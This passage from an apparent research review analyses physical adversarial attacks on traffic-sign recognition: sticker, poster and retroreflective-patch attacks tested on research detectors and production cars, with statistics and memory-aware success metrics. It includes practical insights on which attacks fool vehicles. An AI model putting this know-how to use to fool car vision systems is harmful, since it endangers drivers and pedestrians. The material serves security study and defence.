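It photographs each print at five distances, three angles and three lighting levels, or 45 times:

$$160\times 5\times 3\times 3=7{,}200\text{ photographs}$$

At one photograph a minute, this would take 120 hours, plus time to move equipment or wait for clouds. DiffSign reports computing times of 27 to 63 minutes per design for its own attack and FTE. At that rate, the 160 designs would take three to seven days on one graphics processor. The project is large for a single paper but possible.

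Adding controls would increase the fieldwork by only about 16%. Clean prints of the five signs would need 225 photographs, and one random pattern for each attack and sign would need another 900. These controls would let researchers distinguish transfer from errors on clean signs and from the effect of simply covering part of the sign.

Running every attacked photograph through all eight networks gives 57,600 predictions. Of these, 7,200 test a print on its own surrogate and the other 50,400 measure transfer. The transfer results require no extra prints, trips or photographs, and the team already needs the eight networks to craft the attacks.

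Cost can explain why a study uses one sign, a few distances or only sunny weather, but not why a team that already has the photographs tests them on only one open classifier. Even a study with one print and 45 photographs could report results for eight networks instead of one, and teams could do the same with footage they already have.

Testing more networks would not make up for a lack of different prints, though, because photographs of the same print share its peculiarities and the eight networks would all label the same images. A team that reports 50,400 transfer results should still calculate its uncertainty from the 160 prints and be cautious about applying the results beyond the five signs.

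## Tests on production vehicles

Jia and colleagues kept one 2021 car from detecting a speed-limit sign, which left open whether such attacks work on other makes. Wang and colleagues drove four production cars past signs made with the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks and presented the results at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025. The attacks succeeded in 6.67% of the combinations they tried, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

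### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which cars they tested. Their published list contains the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson, but one of the five is a decoy. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limits, and Car 2 recognised both.

The team developed each of the three attacks on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. For the stop sign, it used versions trained on COCO, and for a 25 mph speed-limit sign, it trained its own on ARTS, a US traffic-sign dataset. This produced 12 altered signs.

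All three attacks were reconstructions, but they seem to have been about as strong as the originals or stronger. With the original surrogates and distances, RP2 hid the sign in 60.5% of frames (63.5% in the original paper) and FTE in 98.7% (98.8% in the original), while SIB did better than the original. This check did not cover transfer.

Each drive began about 50 metres from the sign, farther away than the car could detect a clean sign. The car approached at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof, in afternoon sun of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. Speed limits had the later cutoff because all three cars that read them waited until then to display them.

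The cars recognised the clean signs on all 15 drives. The table shows on how many of three drives each attack hid the sign.

| Attack | Surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | YOLOv5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
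| FTE | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the 30 combinations always succeeded and the other 28 never did. Both successes were among the six designs tested on Car 2's stop-sign function. The 6.67% is therefore the success rate for a design and car chosen at random from the table. An attacker who could try all six stop-sign designs on Car 2 would need only one to work.

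Previously published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would succeed. RP2, which had the lowest rate, hid a sign from a car, while FTE, which had the highest, did not. Neither surrogate model was better overall, since RP2 worked only with Faster R-CNN and SIB only with YOLOv5.

FTE's failure in Wang and colleagues' tests shows that its earlier success does not extend to every car and sign. Jia and colleagues' car result could still be correct, because the two tests differed. Jia and colleagues had whole signs made for a 40 km/h limit, using a detector trained on Chinese signs, whereas Wang and colleagues used stickers for their hiding attacks and tested US signs on different cars.

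Map data cannot explain the failed attacks, because no map would include temporary signs on a parking roof. Wang and colleagues suggest that Car 2's manufacturer may have tuned its stop-sign function to avoid false alarms, or may use an older model, but they could not check either idea.

### What three drives can show

Three failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack never works. If it succeeds on each drive with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

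$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Drives without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |

Any single result of zero successes in three drives is thus consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%. Similarly, an attack that works on only 37% of drives would still succeed three times out of three in 5% of tests.

Pooling the 18 speed-limit combinations gives more information than looking at each one alone. The attacks failed on all 54 drives, so if the drives were independent, the average success rate is unlikely to be above 5.4%. This limit holds even if the rates differ between combinations, because for a given average, 54 failures are most likely when all the rates are equal. One or two of the combinations could still have a moderate success rate, but most could not. However, the drives were not fully independent, because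 the three for each combination used the same print in similar light.

Wang and colleagues report that the overall rate of 6.67% is statistically significant (p < 0.02) in four different tests, but they do not state the rate they tested it against. They write that they cannot calculate significance for individual combinations because three identical results have zero variance. Zero variance does rule out tests that divide by the standard deviation, but the bound above can still be calculated.

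They also argue that a few more drives would probably not change the results, because no combination had both successes and failures. This is reasonable. An attack with a 50% success rate would give mixed results in 75% of sets of three drives, so if such rates were common, several of the 30 combinations should have been mixed. Most of the true rates are probably close to 0% or 100%.

Testing 14 signs three times each took over two hours per car. The team estimated that 30 drives per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

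More drives would not make up for testing only four cars, one of which was vulnerable. Even if the four were a random sample of car models, the 95% confidence interval for the share of vulnerable models would run from about 1% to 81%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is the combined market share of all five listed brands, including the decoy. Without the decoy, the share would be between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand is the decoy. The estimate also assumes that one model represents every car its brand sells.

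### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars kept a detected sign in memory until passing it, a behaviour they call spatial memorisation. To test for it, they parked a car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been.

A car that had retained a speed limit sign would display the limit after passing the empty spot. A car that had retained a stop sign would display the symbol until it passed the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 did this in every trial, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds. Car 1 did not retain the sign in any trial.

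The team thinks this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. One detection during the approach is enough for the car to display the sign, even if the attack works the rest of the time.

The pattern across the cars supports this explanation only partly. All six attacks on Car 1 failed although it had no such memory, and the only car the attacks fooled, Car 2, did have it. The scoring may have put attacks on Car 1 at a similar disadvantage, because even a brief display of the stop sign before the car passed it seems to have counted as a failed attack. For speed limits, the display stayed unchanged until the car reached the sign, so testers could not tell whether the car had detected the altered sign once or throughout the approach.

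### Every moment or any moment

Suppose a car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign and put it in memory. A hiding attack has to succeed every time. If the chances are independent and the attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $h_j$, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach with probability

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j$$

An appearing attack fails only if the car misses the false sign at every moment. If the car detects it at moment $j$ with probability $a_j$, the chance that the false sign gets into memory is

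$$P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

If ten moments are independent, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one hides the sign at all ten on $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of approaches. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once on $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of approaches.

Real detection moments are correlated, because a pattern that fools a detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. If the outcome were the same at all ten moments, the hiding attack would succeed on 90% of approaches and the appearing attack on 10%. The real rate for each attack probably lies between this figure and the one for independent moments.

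The average success rate over frames can therefore be very misleading. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works in one part of the car's approach and always works in the other. The average is 50% whether the attack hides a sign or makes one appear. But on a car with spatial memorisation, the hiding attack would always fail and the appearing attack would always succeed.

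### The system-level metrics

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two metrics that researchers can calculate without a car. Let $d$ be the distance at which the model detects a clean sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest time the system needs to memorise a sign. The car then has $m=d/(vt)$ chances to memorise it. Researchers divide the distance into $n$ equal segments and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each, $f_{HA}^i$ for hiding and $f_{AA}^i$ for appearing. The system-level rates are

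$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{HA}^{i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{AA}^{i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

The exponent is the number of chances to memorise the sign within one segment. If both attacks succeed in 50% of frames throughout and there are five chances, SysHA is about 3% and SysAA about 97%.

The team used these metrics to rescore the outdoor stop-sign tests at 0 to 30 metres. They averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second.

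| Hiding attack | Surrogate, frames | Surrogate, SysHA | Unseen detectors, frames | Unseen detectors, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE drops to 5.2% on its own surrogate mainly because it hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. Its much better results at other distances cannot offset that low rate.

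The scores for unseen detectors are averages over six models, some of which probably missed the sign much more consistently than others. If all six had matched RP2's average frame rates, the formula would give a SysHA of about 4%, not 14.5%. The cars varied even more, with one vulnerable and three resistant.

The metrics depend heavily on $t$, which nobody has measured precisely. The memory experiment showed that one second is long enough, but a shorter time might also be enough. For SIB on its surrogate at 30 mph, the formula gives a hiding rate of about 70% if the car needs a full second and about 0.1% if it needs 0.05 seconds. The published 45.1% is an average over this range that treats every value as equally likely.

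Speed matters for the same reason. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. With $t$ at one second, SIB's rate on its surrogate falls from about 70% at 30 mph to 12% at 5 mph. The roof tests were therefore unusually hard for hiding attacks, and some attacks that failed in them might work at normal driving speed. The formula leaves out motion blur and other effects of speed, so confirming this would require faster drives.

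### Comparing 6.67% with 51.6%

The 51.6% average is mostly a share of video frames, while the 6.67% average is a share of combinations in which the attack hid the sign for an entire approach. On the six unseen detectors, the re-created attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average but scored only 12.6% by SysHA. The change of metric alone therefore accounts for much of the gap, regardless of any difference between research models and cars.

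The remaining difference is too small to show that production models resist transfer better than research models. If the 30 combinations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for two successes is about 1% to 22%, which includes 12.6%. Wang and colleagues consider the rescored results consistent with the vehicle tests. However, they calculated SysHA for 25 to 35 mph, and it would be lower at the 5 mph used in the rooftop tests, so the closeness of the two figures is not strong evidence for the metric.

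Rescoring can also change which attack looks stronger. On its surrogate, SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing attack. With memory taken into account, the appearing attack had the higher success rate, 87.6% to 45.1%. On unseen detectors, the rates were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

It can also make an improvement to an attack's design look much less valuable. Zhao and colleagues placed a pattern that works at short range inside one that works at long range, to make a false sign detectable at more distances. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack, the frame-level rate rose by an average of 22%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler design already produced at least one detection on almost every approach.

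The metrics do not cover attacks that make a car read one sign as another. The success of these attacks would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If it does, the driver sees the car's last reading of a speed-limit sign before passing it; otherwise, the driver sees the first. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the cars replace earlier readings.

### DiffSign on two cars

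An appearing attack has the highest success rate on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that DiffSign's posters fooled two commercial systems from leading car brands on 97% of drives.

The team used a false 5 km/h speed limit and, in tests of one car, a false "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the posters either directly in front of the car or off to the side, and drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon. A person in the back seat watched the dashboard and central display for the sign. After each drive, the team moved the car away and checked that its memory was clear to avoid counting one detection twice.

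The paper does not give the number of scenarios or separate results for each car, sign or position. Twenty-nine successes in 30 drives would round to 97%, but with so few drives the true rate could be as low as about 85%. The team did not test an unoptimised poster on the cars, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the optimisation.

This 97% is compatible with the 6.67% from the four-car study. Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which must work throughout the approach on a car with spatial memorisation, while DiffSign's false sign needs to be detected only once. If a car had ten independent chances to detect the false sign, a 30% detection rate at each would give a 97% success rate. DiffSign also makes its pictures by a different method, and the team tested other signs on only two cars, whose makes it does not name.

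A car must detect a false stop sign early enough to stop for it. The DiffSign team also tested false stop signs in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each attack. The simulated car stopped in every run with DiffSign's sign and in none with SIB's. The team attributes this to distance, because in its outdoor comparison on YOLOv3, SIB's sign worked only within about 15 metres, while DiffSign's worked from as far as 30. A speed-limit display does not depend on early detection, because the car can still show the false limit after passing the sign.

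### Reflective patches on speed-limit signs

A hiding attack can also work on production cars, even on speed-limit signs, where every attack in the four-car study failed. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) used patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source and keeps road signs visible at night. The patches match the colour of the sign by day, but look much brighter to a car's camera when its headlights shine on them.

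The tests used a Japanese 30 km/h sign, a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note. Each car approached the sign 20 times from 50 metres at 5 km/h, both with and without the patches. The corrected rate uses the earlier formula for removing errors on clean signs.

| Car | Clean sign not recognised | Patched sign not recognised | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 5% | 60% | 58% |
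| Nissan e-Note | 10% | 75% | 72% |

With 20 drives per condition, chance is very unlikely to explain either increase, but the rates themselves are less certain. The 95% confidence intervals for the uncorrected results run from 36% to 81% for the Yaris and from 51% to 91% for the e-Note. A car that misses 5% or 10% of clean signs would usually recognise three out of three, so the four-car study's perfect baseline does not show that its cars never miss clean signs.

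Tsuruoka and colleagues show examples of two kinds of error. The Yaris continued to display an earlier 50 km/h limit, while the e-Note displayed 60 km/h. The second error is a misreading, so the 75% includes misread signs as well as hidden ones.

Hiding a sign at 5 km/h should be difficult, because the approach takes 36 seconds. If the car had an independent chance to memorise the sign every second, an attack would need about a 98.6% chance of working each second to succeed on 60% of approaches. The reflective patches may come close to that rate. In separate drives with the team's own camera and models, patches on a 65 mph sign caused errors in at least 96% of frames at every distance from 15 to 50 metres. Patches on a stop sign were less consistent, with error rates of 28% to 78% at 15 to 20 metres, so they would probably do worse on a car that memorises signs. The team did not test the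 patches on a production system.

Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute their success to the steady reflection and suggest that the cars' memory kept the success rate from being higher, but they did not check whether either car had spatial memorisation. They describe the memory found in earlier work as very short, although Wang and colleagues had found that it lasted at least a minute.

The lighting also differed. The reflective attack worked on more than 90% of images of the 65 mph sign in light of up to 4,000 lux, far dimmer than the afternoon sun on the parking roof. The production-car test compared the patched sign only with a clean one, so a reflective patch placed at random might have caused some of the same errors. The test therefore shows that an altered sign can fool two unknown systems, but not how much using a surrogate model to choose the patch's position contributed.

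All three teams included Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, and no independent group appears to have repeated any of these vehicle tests.

### Vehicle tests in 2026

No study published in 2026 appears to have tested altered signs on a production car's own recognition system. Researchers have instead used cars to carry a separate camera. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* did so in its car-park drives, and *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* describes tests at 10 and 30 km/h with a camera mounted on the rear-view mirror. The higher speed is six times the 5 km/h at which the Yaris and e-Note approached the patched sign. Such drives include motion and changing distance, but not the manufacturer's camera, its recognition model or any memory for signs.
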